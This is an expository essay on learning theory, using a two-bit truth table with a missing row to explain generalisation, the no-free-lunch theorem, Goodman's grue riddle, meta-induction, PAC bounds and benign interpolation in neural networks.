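# What it means for a learner to generalise well to unseen inputs

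## The learner, the unseen input and the question

A learner generalises when it applies what it learned from earlier cases to cases it has not met. A child who has handled a few cups recognises a new one, and a spam filter that learned from last month's mail sorts this morning's. Psychologists study generalisation in people, and computer scientists study it in machines, where it is almost the whole point of learning, because the old cases come with their answers and only the new ones need a prediction.

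People in both fields say that one learner generalises better than another. This comparison needs a standard, and the right standard is less obvious than it looks. The examples seen so far usually fit many different rules, and those rules disagree about new cases. Anyone who calls a learner good at generalising therefore holds some view about which rule it should have followed, or about which cases it will meet.

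### A truth table with a missing row

An *input* is whatever the learner must respond to, such as an e-mail, a photograph or a string of bits. An *output* is the response, such as "spam" or "not spam", 0 or 1. A *target function*, written f, fixes the correct output for every input. The *training examples* are a finite list of inputs with their correct outputs, (x₁, f(x₁)) up to (xₙ, f(xₙ)). A *learner* is any rule that takes such a list and returns predictions for other inputs. This deliberately loose definition covers a neural network together with its training procedure, a statistician working by hand, and someone who ignores the examples and flips a coin. An *unseen input* is an input that does not occur among the training examples.

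This picture leaves out noise by assuming that every input has exactly one right output and that every training example shows it. This is often false of real data, where two people may label the same photograph differently. The simplification does no harm at this stage, because the difficulty of generalising well arises even when all the examples are correct.

It appears in a case small enough to write out in full. Let the inputs be pairs of bits, so that there are only four: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The learner sees three of them with their outputs:

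- 00 → 0
- 01 → 1
- 10 → 1

The learner must now give an output for the unseen input 11. Sixteen functions take two bits and return one, and the three examples rule out fourteen of them. The two that fit all three examples are OR, which returns 1 when at least one of the bits is 1, and XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one of them is. For 11, OR gives 1 and XOR gives 0.

Two ordinary learners can predict different outputs for 11. A nearest-neighbour learner copies the output of the most similar example. The inputs 01 and 10 each differ from 11 in one bit, while 00 differs in two. Both of the closer inputs have output 1, so this learner predicts 1. Another learner assumes that the output is always the XOR of some subset of the input bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. The example 10 → 1 puts the first bit in the subset and 01 → 1 puts the second bit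 in, so for 11 this learner computes 1 XOR 1 and predicts 0. The learners disagree because they have different *inductive biases*, not because either made a mistake. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one way of extending the data to new inputs over another that fits the data equally well.

### Three uses of one word

"Generalisation" has several meanings in the literature, and some apparent disagreements about it are only disagreements about which meaning is in play. A perspective paper by 25 researchers from computer science and neighbouring fields sorts them out. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, distinguish a process, a product and an operator. (The paper began as a preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it on 15 September 2025, according to Bielefeld University's *Humans and machines learn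 differently* (2025).)

The process is constructing something general from particular examples. The product is the resulting concept, category, rule or model. The operator is the application of that product to new data. One of the paper's examples is the rule that bigger dogs tend to weigh more. Arriving at the rule after seeing a number of dogs is the process, the rule is the product, and using it to guess a dog's weight from its size is the operator. In the truth-table case, the process leads from three rows to a function, the product might be the function OR, and the operator is the application of OR to the input 11, which returns 1.

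Whether a learner generalises *well* depends on whether the operator, which applies a learned rule to new data, gives the right answers. Ilievski and colleagues do not define the operator by its success, since one can apply a bad rule to new data as easily as a good one. But they treat accurate prediction on new data as central to what machine learning means by generalisation.

The distinction matters because a learner can generalise in one of the three senses but not the others. Suppose a lookup table stores the three rows it has seen and returns 0 for anything else. It answers 0 for the missing row, exactly as the XOR-of-a-subset learner does. Someone interested in the process or the product would say that the lookup table has not generalised, because it memorised three facts and fell back on a default. Someone scoring the answers cannot tell the two learners apart, and if the target is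 XOR, both get full marks. On a larger problem their scores would soon differ, because a fixed default would be wrong on about half of the unseen rows of a long XOR table.

Ilievski and colleagues, following earlier work in psychology, divide generalisation into abstraction from instances, extension of an existing scheme to further situations, and analogy, which carries a scheme over into a new setting. The question here concerns only abstraction, which is what a learner does when it starts from examples and ends with predictions. They note that mathematical theories of generalisation have mostly dealt with abstraction, and that the theory of the other two is less well established.

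### Four ways to count errors

Scoring the answers takes some definitions. Write h(x) for the learner's prediction on input x, after it has seen the training examples.

The *training error* is the fraction of training examples on which h is wrong. It is the only one of the four quantities that the learner can compute.

The *risk* is the expected error on an input that comes from a stated distribution D, that is, from an assignment of a probability D(x) to each input:

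risk(h) = Σₓ D(x) · [h(x) ≠ f(x)]

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Nothing in the formula keeps the already seen inputs out of the sum, so a learner can earn part of a low risk by memory alone.

The *generalisation gap* is the risk minus the training error. It measures how much worse the learner does in general than on the training examples.

The *off-training-set error* is the average of the same bracket over unseen inputs only. Memory is no help here.

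Suppose D gives each of the four inputs in the truth table a probability of 1/4. The scores are then as follows for the two ways of fitting the data and a learner that ignores the data and always outputs 0.

| Predictions for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Target | Training error | Risk | Gap | Off-training-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (fits, answers 1) | OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (fits, answers 1) | XOR | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
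| 0, 1, 1, 0 (fits, answers 0) | OR | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 (fits, answers 0) | XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (always 0) | OR | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (always 0) | XOR | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 0 |

Of the four, the generalisation gap has the most promising name and is the easiest to misread. When the target is OR, the learner that fits the three rows and answers 0 on the fourth has a gap of 1/4. The learner that always answers 0 has a gap of only 1/12, but its risk is three times as high. Its gap is small because it does nearly as badly on the examples as it does in general.

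The same thing happens on a realistic scale. Suppose a target function returns 0 and 1 equally often, and a learner sees 1,000 examples drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.). If the learner always guesses 0, its risk is exactly 1/2. Because the guess does not depend on the sample, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the risk, and it will lie within about three percentage points of 1/2 in 95% of samples. The gap between training error and risk is therefore close to zero, even though the learner has learned nothing. Another learner might fit all 1,000 examples and be wrong on 5% of new ones. Its gap is five points, which is larger than the first learner's is likely to be, but it is the better learner because its risk is 5% rather than 50%. A small gap means that the training error is a good estimate of the risk, not that the risk is low.

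Risk and off-training-set error can also differ. When the target is XOR and the learner answers 1 for the input 11, it is wrong on the only input it has not seen. Its off-training-set error is 1, the worst possible, but its risk is only 1/4, because three quarters of the probability lies on rows it has already seen. If D gave 11 a probability of only 1/100, the risk would fall to 1/100 and the off-training-set error would stay at 1. For a spam filter that meets the same few messages again and again, risk may well be the more useful measure. But risk does not isolate what a learner does with unseen inputs, because it also counts performance on inputs the learner has seen. This matters most when the set of possible inputs is small. When there are so many inputs that a new one is almost never a repeat, the two measures nearly coincide, provided that both weight the unseen inputs in the same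 way.

These four quantities can't be used to choose the learner's answer. Three of them depend on f(11), which is unknown, and the fourth, the training error, is zero for both of the functions that fit. A score against a single target is also weak evidence of a learner's skill. The learner that always outputs 0 gets a perfect off-training-set score when the target is XOR, even though it ignores the training data. Rating the learner itself requires an assumption about which target functions it will face and how often, because all learners have the same average off-training-set error when every possible target is counted equally.

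### Where the question comes from

The problem of what answer to give on an unseen input came up in a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum for rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry published an edited group chat about the slides for a talk by Lucius. The talk proposed, with a good deal of admitted hand-waving, that neural networks generalise because training one is a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program consistent with the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

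Lucius said in the chat that the subject had seemed so important because the central puzzle about general intelligence had been how any algorithm "generalises at all, ever, even a little bit" from old data to new. After first seeing an explainer video about deep learning, Lucius rewatched it repeatedly, looking for the part that explained how this happens, but did not find it. Solomonoff induction at least showed how to pick a good hypothesis from the many that fit the data. The truth table with its missing row is the smallest example of this puzzle.

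Kaarel set out doubts about the explanation in a long comment under the post. The comment, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff induction* ("afaik" means "as far as I know" and "sth" means "something"), was posted on or before 12 December 2024. Kaarel considers Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are bits, because they are easy to think about. A learner sees some input-output pairs and must predict the outputs for new inputs. Kaarel then asks what "generalizing well" should mean in this setting, and says that the answer "isn't so clear to me".

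Three proposals follow.

1. A learner generalises well if it does well on problems like the given one that come up in practice.
2. A learner generalises well if it would do well in practice after the removal of all information about the situation that produced the problem.
3. Instead of defining the phrase any further, one can take as the model of good generalisation a predictor that gives smaller Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) more weight in advance and then conditions on the outputs it has seen.

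Kaarel moves on from the first proposal because solving a problem that comes up in practice would make one want to look at where it came from, and that data does not seem to belong in the set-up. The second proposal removes this data but still "doesn't seem like such a clean criterion". The third supposes that a single circuit, picked at random with a bias towards small ones, produced all the outputs, seen and unseen, so prediction becomes a probability calculation. In a footnote added later, in the version under the post by Lucius and colleagues, Kaarel mentions that one could do the same with programs instead of circuits, and calls the result an alternative "principled generalization baseline/ceiling".

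The third proposal has a different status from the other two. Kaarel suggests that if someone could show that another learner behaves like the circuit predictor, we could be "sort of happy" with that as an explanation of why the other learner generalises well, without having to say more exactly what generalising well is. Kaarel does not claim that generalising well means agreeing with the circuit predictor. This approach may avoid the question, or it may only move it to the choice of circuits and of how to measure their size. Kaarel acknowledges that different reasonable choices probably give different predictors.

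The list also leaves out the standard that most machine learning courses begin with, which is low risk on new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. That standard requires a distribution over inputs within one problem, while Kaarel's proposals are about which problems a learner should be good at.

Some verdicts in the same comment depend on what it means to generalise well. Kaarel suspects that many ways of doing Bayesian inference with neural networks (start with a spread of possible parameter settings, then reweight them by how well they fit the data) generalise badly. The example is a network in the limit of infinite width, though Kaarel warns that the calculations behind it were loose. One reason for the verdict is that such a network behaves quite unlike the circuit predictor. That is a good reason if the circuit predictor is the right standard, but a verdict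 reached this way can't also be used as evidence for the standard. Elsewhere in the comment, good generalisation means generalisation "at least as good as deep learning", to which Kaarel adds, "whatever that means, let's say".

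## Why the seen examples do not settle the unseen ones

Three rows of the truth table do not determine the fourth. A few hundred more rows would not fix this, at least as long as every target function counts equally. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave the general result, now called the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from inputs that come with their correct outputs).

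### The theorem and its proof

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version short enough to state in full. Let there be finitely many inputs and a finite set Y of possible outputs, and write |Y| for the number of outputs. Fix which inputs the learner sees, leaving at least one unseen. Now run the learner on every possible target function in turn, and each time record its off-training-set error. The average of these errors is

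(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

for every learner. With two outputs it is 1/2, and with the ten digits of handwriting recognition it is 9/10. Random guessing gets the same score.

The case of two outputs has a short proof. Take any target function f and build its partner f′ by keeping f's outputs on the seen inputs and flipping its output on every unseen one. The learner gets the same training examples from f as from f′, so it makes the same predictions h in both cases. On any unseen input x, f(x) and f′(x) differ, and h(x) equals exactly one of them. So h is wrong about x for one of the two targets and right for the other. Taking all the unseen inputs together,

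error(h, f) + error(h, f′) = 1

Flipping twice restores f, so the whole set of functions splits into such pairs. The average is 1/2 within each pair and therefore 1/2 overall.

If there are more than two possible outputs, we can number them from 0 to |Y| − 1 and replace the pair with a group of |Y| functions. Each function adds a different one of these numbers to f's output on every unseen input, wrapping around to 0 after |Y| − 1. On any unseen input, the functions give each possible output exactly once, so h is right for one function and wrong for the other |Y| − 1.

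The proof holds however many examples the learner sees and however it uses them, but it makes two assumptions. The first is that the choice of training inputs is the same for both functions in a pair. A teacher who studies the whole function before deciding which rows to show could break the pairing, since the choice of rows would then carry information about the rest. The second is that each answer is scored only as right or wrong. Suppose instead that the learner may answer with any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the square of the distance from the truth. Answering 1/2 then always gives a loss of 1/4, while answering 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 1/2. A learner that always answers 1/2 therefore does better, but only by hedging, which doesn't require looking at the examples.

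We can check the theorem by hand on the missing-row example. The sixteen functions of two bits form eight pairs, one for each way of filling in the three seen rows. The table shows the case of a learner that answers with the output it has seen most often.

| Outputs seen for 00, 01, 10 | Target if 11 → 0 | Target if 11 → 1 | Majority answer | Target it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | AND | 0 | AND |
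| 0, 0, 1 | first bit only | first bit | 0 | first bit |
| 0, 1, 0 | second bit only | second bit | 0 | second bit |
| 0, 1, 1 | XOR | OR | 1 | XOR |
| 1, 0, 0 | neither bit | bits equal | 0 | bits equal |
| 1, 0, 1 | not second bit | second implies first | 1 | not second bit |
| 1, 1, 0 | not first bit | first implies second | 1 | not first bit |
| 1, 1, 1 | not both | always 1 | 1 | not both |

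The majority learner is wrong about eight of the sixteen targets, and a learner that always gives the minority answer is wrong about the other eight.

When there is more than one unseen input, all learners have the same spread of errors across the possible cases, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, describe bowls of oatmeal by temperature, colour and smell, each with two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Someone who has tasted six kinds has two left to predict, and those two could turn out in four ways. Any prediction is right about both bowls in one of the four cases, about one bowl in two cases, and about neither in one. The spread is also the same for all learners when they are told the answer after each prediction. Over three breakfasts there are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting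 each morning from the mornings before. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

The theorem also covers procedures for choosing among learners, since any such procedure is itself a learner. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists with the same set of favourite methods. One uses cross-validation, which means holding back some of the examples, training every method on the rest, and keeping the method that does best on those held back. The other keeps the method that does worst. Averaged over all targets, the two have the same off-training-set error. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct a target on which the second scientist wins, and that nobody would choose to work that way. Preferring cross-validation must therefore reflect some belief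 about which targets are likely, which Wolpert says is very difficult to express mathematically.

### Grue emeralds and matching bits

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that telling a learner to expect the pattern so far to continue is empty advice until someone says which pattern. In his example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), a thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a fixed time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. If every emerald examined before t has been green, then every one of them has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but the first implies that any emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

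The common objection that grue is artificial, because its definition mentions a time and green's does not, depends on which words we treat as basic. Let *bleen* apply to blue things examined before t, and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen if not", so in their language the definition of "green" would mention a time. Counting logic gates raises the same difficulty, since a function that takes one gate in one toolkit may take several in another.

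The grue problem also applies to the missing row. The nearest-neighbour learner answered 1 for the input 11 because 11 differs from 01 and from 10 in only one bit. Someone whose basic words for pairs of bits are "matching" (00 and 11) and "mixed" (01 and 10) would see from the three examples that a matching pair gives 0 and mixed pairs give 1, and would therefore answer 0 for 11. Both methods assume that similar inputs have similar outputs, but they give opposite answers from the same three rows because they define similarity differently.

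The theorem treats target functions as bare lists of outputs, none more natural than any other. Goodman's argument applies even if we drop that assumption and favour functions that look regular, because the examples do not determine what counts as regular. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) reads the theorem and the riddle together in this way, and treats the respects in which the future resembles the past as a choice that comes before induction and that induction cannot certify. Goodman's argument allows that some vocabularies may be better than others, but the reason for preferring one has to come from something other than the emeralds already examined.

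The Stanford Encyclopedia entry offers a reply that tries not to favour any vocabulary. It judges a rule for making conjectures by whether the rule eventually settles on the truth, whatever the truth is. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue, with a switching time that could be any time. One rule conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, then adopts the grue hypothesis with that switching time. It ends up right in every case. A rival rule always conjectures that the colour is about to switch. If all emeralds are in fact green, it keeps predicting a switch and never settles on the truth. Speakers of the grue language would have to agree with this verdict, because it depends on which rule reaches the truth, not on the words used to express it.

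The two rules do differ in this way, but the difference depends on which possibilities are listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that philosophers have constructed other lists on which the same test favours projecting "grue" from a sample of green emeralds. The test also assesses only where a rule ends up in the long run, so the next emerald might still be any colour, and a learner with one missing row has no long run in which to correct itself.

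### Is every learner as good as every other?

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem for more than it proves. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) complains that machine learning researchers use the theorem to claim that no model is always better than another, when its content is closer to "you can't learn from data without making assumptions". Wolpert never claimed that all learners do equally well in practice, and the original paper emphatically denies it. The paper does make the weaker but still strong claim that there are no distinctions between learners *a priori*, that is, before any assumption about the targets.

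The main objection is that a uniform average makes an assumption of its own. If each of the sixteen truth tables has probability 1/16, the probability that 11 gives 1 is 8/16 before the learner sees anything. After the learner has seen the other three rows, two tables remain and one of them gives 1, so the probability is still 1/2. In a longer table, each unseen row stays at 1/2 however many rows the learner sees. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, gives a formula for this, which he traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It says that if k of the first n cases had a property, the probability that the next case has it is 1/2, whatever k is. Lattimore and Hutter point out that on such an assumption a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. All learners tie in the uniform case, which Rao and colleagues, in a 1995 paper that Sterkenburg and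 Grünwald quote, called "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

The tie disappears if OR and XOR are not equally probable. For example, if OR is three times as probable, answering 1 has an expected error of 1/4, and answering 0 has an expected error of 3/4.

Wolpert has answered this objection more than once. According to Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool for comparing learners, and the theorem does not assume that the universe follows it or that it represents ignorance. Moreover, anyone who merely says that the real distribution is not uniform has given no reason to prefer one learner to another, since the weights might favour XOR instead. The missing row bears this out. Let OR and XOR each be a million times more probable than any other function, and the distribution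 is as far from uniform as one likes, but the fourth row remains a coin toss. For a fixed set of seen rows, the proof needs equal weights only within each pair. (If the tie is to hold whichever row is missing, all sixteen weights must be equal, because one can turn any truth table into any other by flipping single rows.)

Wolpert also repeats the argument one level up. Average over all the distributions that one might put on the targets, and again no learner comes out ahead. There are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" on which learner A beats learner B as the other way round. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that this brings the uniform assumption back in by another door. Let q be the probability that some distribution gives to OR once the three rows are in. If q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its average is

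∫₀¹ q dq = 1/2

which is where the argument began. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same complaint. They also ask what it could mean for whole target functions to have objective chances, and argue that whoever claims that all learners are equivalent has to justify the average behind the claim.

Both sides seem partly right. Non-uniformity alone is no reason to prefer a particular learner, but no one has to treat a uniform average as the neutral starting point.

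A weaker result holds without any averaging: for every learner, there is some target on which it does badly and another learner does well. For example, the learner that answers 1 fails on XOR, where the learner that answers 0 succeeds. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this type for learners that watch an endless sequence of bits and predict each one before it appears. If success means always being right from some point on, every learner has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite and therefore succeeds only where the original fails.

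Belot also proves that for some kinds of learner, there is always a better one. For the kind just described, if a learner fails on some sequence, we can build a new learner that predicts this sequence for as long as the data agree with it, and copies the old learner after the first disagreement. The new learner succeeds on every sequence the old one did, and also on this one. So although no learner succeeds on every sequence, some are strictly better than others by this measure.

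### Justifying a learner relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that much of the trouble comes from the theorem's definition of a learner as a function of the data alone. Many standard methods also need a *model*, which may be a set of candidate functions or a prior distribution over hypotheses. The user supplies the model, and with it the inductive bias. The question is then whether the method uses that model well.

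Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a given class F the function with the fewest errors on the training examples. If the n examples are i.i.d., its expected risk exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. For 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples this comes to about two percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the function with the most training errors, ends up equally close to the *worst* function in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to say that these two methods are equally justified.

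The bound is consistent with a theorem on which the two methods tie, mainly because every class of functions is useless under the uniform average. The best and worst members of the class both have a risk close to 1/2, so it makes no difference which of them a method gets near. Wherever the class contains a function much better than chance, empirical risk minimisation finds one nearly as good if it has enough examples. The bound also concerns risk, while the theorem concerns off-training-set error, but this difference explains little. For inputs of 40 bits drawn uniformly, and fewer than a million examples, the expected values of the two differ by less than about one in a million.

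Wolpert does not accept such bounds as a reason for choosing a learner. The bounds hold the target fixed and average over the samples that might have been drawn, but someone choosing a learner knows the sample and not the target. Going from a statement about a fixed target to one about a known sample requires a distribution over targets. Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians have long disagreed about this, and the bounds do not resolve the disagreement.

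The bound is no use for the missing row, since it comes to about 0.55 for three examples and a class of six functions. The prediction there depends entirely on the model, which is the class of functions the user supplies. If the user supplies the six functions whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1, only OR fits the examples. If the user instead supplies the four functions that take the XOR of some subset of the bits, only XOR fits. The same method gives opposite answers for the missing row because the models differ, not because the method is flawed.

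Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that a justification relative to a model still leaves the model itself to be justified, and the reasons for choosing it will rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. They conclude that the theorem leaves us with David Hume's original problem of induction, the question of how observed cases could give us a reason to believe anything about unobserved ones. They also note that neural networks fit their account badly. A large network can represent almost any function, so we learn little about its bias from the class of functions it can represent, and much of that bias lies in the training procedure.

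### Following whichever method has done best

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz would like to do without the model. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2017), he describes the theorem as a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism and responds with a strategy called meta-induction. A meta-inductivist tracks how well other people's methods have predicted and bases each prediction on what the successful ones are predicting, rather than predicting emeralds or bits directly.

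The simplest version copies whichever method is currently ahead. It can fail if two methods alternate in the lead and each starts failing as soon as it gets ahead. A better version takes a weighted average of the predictions, with more weight on methods that have done better. In the long run it does at least as well as the best method it can observe, and the proof makes no assumption about the sequence. It may do slightly worse in the short run, while it learns which methods work.

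Schurz uses this to build a two-step argument for ordinary induction. The first step is the mathematical guarantee, which holds in every possible world. The second is the observation that inductive methods have so far been more successful than their rivals in our world. So meta-induction currently supports using induction. The link post *A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume's Problem of Induction* quotes Schurz as saying that the justification of meta-induction is "mathematically analytical", while that of induction comes from experience. The argument avoids the usual circularity because past success supports induction only through meta-induction, which is justified separately.

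Schurz and Wolpert give different but compatible explanations of why the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out meta-induction's guarantee. According to Schurz, a uniform distribution over endless sequences gives probability zero to the set of all worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. There are uncountably many such worlds, and they are the ones in which intelligent prediction has any chance of working, but they contribute nothing to the average. According to Wolpert, the theorem compares learners one at a time and does not cover the relation between their errors, which meta-induction exploits. Wolpert accepts the guarantee but denies that it justifies much of the induction that scientists do, because they do not switch theories after every new observation.

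The optimality guarantee for meta-induction covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. Wolpert compares meta-induction with an anti-inductive rival and notes that for every distribution on which meta-induction does well, there is another on which the rival does equally well. Schurz grants this but answers that the optimality claim never applied to a rival whose predictions are hidden. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, raises the further difficulty that the argument needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of methods.

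A more basic obstacle is that meta-induction needs a long series of predictions, with the right answer revealed after each. A learner faced with the missing row makes only one prediction and gets no correction afterwards. A track record would help if this truth table were one of many similar problems whose answers were already known, but then somebody would have to say which problems count as similar.

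### What a definition has to add

Wolpert gives a formula that shows what is missing. Let w(f) be the weight that a target f has once the examples are in, with the weights adding up to 1. The expected off-training-set error of the predictions h is then

Σ_f w(f) · error(h, f)

One factor depends on the learner and the other on the targets it is likely to face. In Wolpert's terms, a learner generalises well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the distribution of targets. For the missing row, the sum has one term for XOR and one for OR, so answering 1 has an expected error of w(XOR) and answering 0 has an expected error of w(OR). Ranking the two answers therefore requires an assumption about these weights.

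A definition of good generalisation can specify how much weight each possible function gets. Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform distribution with one that favours functions with short descriptions, and they prove that some learner then does better than chance. Wolpert remarks that this simply assumes a particular prior and is "completely consistent" with the theorem. He is right, and the prior may still be justified, but the case for it has to come from outside the theorem.

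Alternatively, a definition can restrict the possible targets and judge the learner by its performance on the worst of those that remain. This avoids probabilities, but the restriction has to exclude some targets that fit the examples. If the remaining targets include both OR and XOR, the output in the fourth row is still undetermined.

The distribution over inputs in the definition of risk does neither of these things. The pairing of targets works for any weights on the unseen inputs, because the learner's prediction on each of those inputs is wrong for exactly one target in the pair. The frequency of the input 11 determines how much a mistake there adds to the risk, but not which answer is correct.

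## Low error on fresh inputs from the same distribution

Learning theory's standard criterion requires low expected error on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. A learner can meet it even if it always gets some unseen inputs wrong, as long as those inputs rarely come up.

### Probably approximately correct

Suppose that the n training examples are i.i.d. draws from a distribution D, that every later input also comes from D, and that the learner picks its prediction rule from a class F of candidates. It still can't promise a low risk outright. The sample may be freakish (the same spam message a thousand times over), and the class may contain no good rule. The criterion allows for both. It holds if for every tolerance ε and every failure rate δ above zero there is some number of examples n such that, whatever D is,

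Pr[ risk(h) ≤ min_{g in F} risk(g) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here h is the rule the learner picks, and the probability is over samples. Such a learner is *probably* (in a share 1 − δ of samples) *approximately* (to within ε of the best rule in the class) *correct*, or PAC. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the original version, which assumed that the class contains the target.

The number n may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on D, which the learner doesn't know. This is a strong guarantee, and it depends on the i.i.d. assumption, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. The uniformity is limited, because it only connects how often each input turns up in training to how often it turns up later, and does not connect the output for 11 to the outputs for 01 and 10.

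### The bound for a finite class

Take a single rule h, fixed before anyone looks at the data. On each example it is either right or wrong, and its chance of being wrong is its risk. Its training error is therefore an average of n independent outcomes, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits how often they stray from the true value:

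Pr[ |training error(h) − risk(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

We can't apply this directly to the rule that the learner picks, because the learner picks it after seeing the data and may have chosen it precisely because it got lucky on them. The remedy is to require that no rule in the class strays. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (this is the union bound), so

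Pr[ some h in F strays by more than ε ] ≤ 2|F|e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2|F|/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is √(ln(40,000)/20,000), or about 0.023. So in at least 95% of samples, every rule, including the one the learner picks, has a training error within about 2.3 percentage points of its risk.

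The PAC criterion follows in one line. Let h be the rule with the lowest training error and g the rule with the lowest risk. Then

risk(h) ≤ training error(h) + ε ≤ training error(g) + ε ≤ risk(g) + 2ε

and the learner ends up within 4.6 points of the best rule in the class. (The bound of about two points given earlier for the same numbers was for the average over samples. This one has to hold in 95% of them.) Enlarging the class is cheap, since its size appears only inside a logarithm: with a million rules the gap rises from 2.3 points to 3.0. Precision is expensive, because halving the gap takes four times as many examples.

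If the class contains the target, we can prove a much tighter bound. A rule with risk above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has risk at most ln(|F|/δ)/n. For the same thousand rules and 10,000 examples, this bound is a tenth of a percentage point.

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so counting the rules doesn't help. The guarantee depends instead on the *capacity* of the class, usually measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a class has a guarantee of this kind if and only if its capacity is finite, and a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Capacity is not the same as the number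 of parameters, since the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

Classes with the same capacity can also contain different rules. Two of the classes used earlier on the truth table were the six functions whose output never drops when an input bit rises, and the four functions that take the XOR of some subset of the bits. Each class can produce all four patterns of outputs on the inputs 01 and 10, but neither can produce all eight patterns on any three inputs, since neither has eight members. Both therefore have the same capacity, a VC dimension of 2, but they lead to opposite answers for the missing row.

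### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

In practice, large neural networks can do well on new inputs even when the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. Sterkenburg and colleagues build their discussion around an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. Zhang's team replaced the training labels in a standard image dataset with random ones and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. With the original labels, the same networks fitted the training data and also did well on new images.

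The random labels make this a puzzle. If there are ten kinds of image, any rule is wrong about nine tenths of new images with random labels, so a network with almost no training error on such data has a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points. Any bound that holds for every distribution must allow for this case, so at that sample size it can't guarantee a small gap on real photographs either. Nor is training limited to a small and simple part of what a network can represent, because a small part could not have fitted the random labels. Zhang's team also switched off the usual forms of regularisation, which trade some fit to the data for a simpler rule. The networks did slightly worse on new images, but still very well.

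Suppose noisy labels make even the best possible rule wrong on a share q of inputs. A learner that fits every training example has zero training error but a risk of at least q, so the gap between them is at least q however much data the learner gets. No bound on this gap can therefore shrink to zero as the data grows. Yet the risk of such learners is often close to the best achievable, a phenomenon known as *benign interpolation*.

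Low risk still works as a standard, because the networks meet it, but there is no guarantee in advance that they will. If someone tests the finished network on 10,000 labelled images set aside from training, there is only one rule to consider, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without the union bound. With 95% confidence, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the risk, whatever the network's capacity, so the test shows that the risk is low but doesn't explain why.

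A learner can fit noise in its training data and still predict well on new inputs. In a 2021 analysis summarised by Sterkenburg and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues studied linear regression with very many variables and found that the fitted function splits into a simple component that does the predicting and a spiky component that fits the noise. We can picture a smooth curve with a very thin spike at each mislabelled point. Few new inputs land on a spike, so the spikes barely raise the risk.

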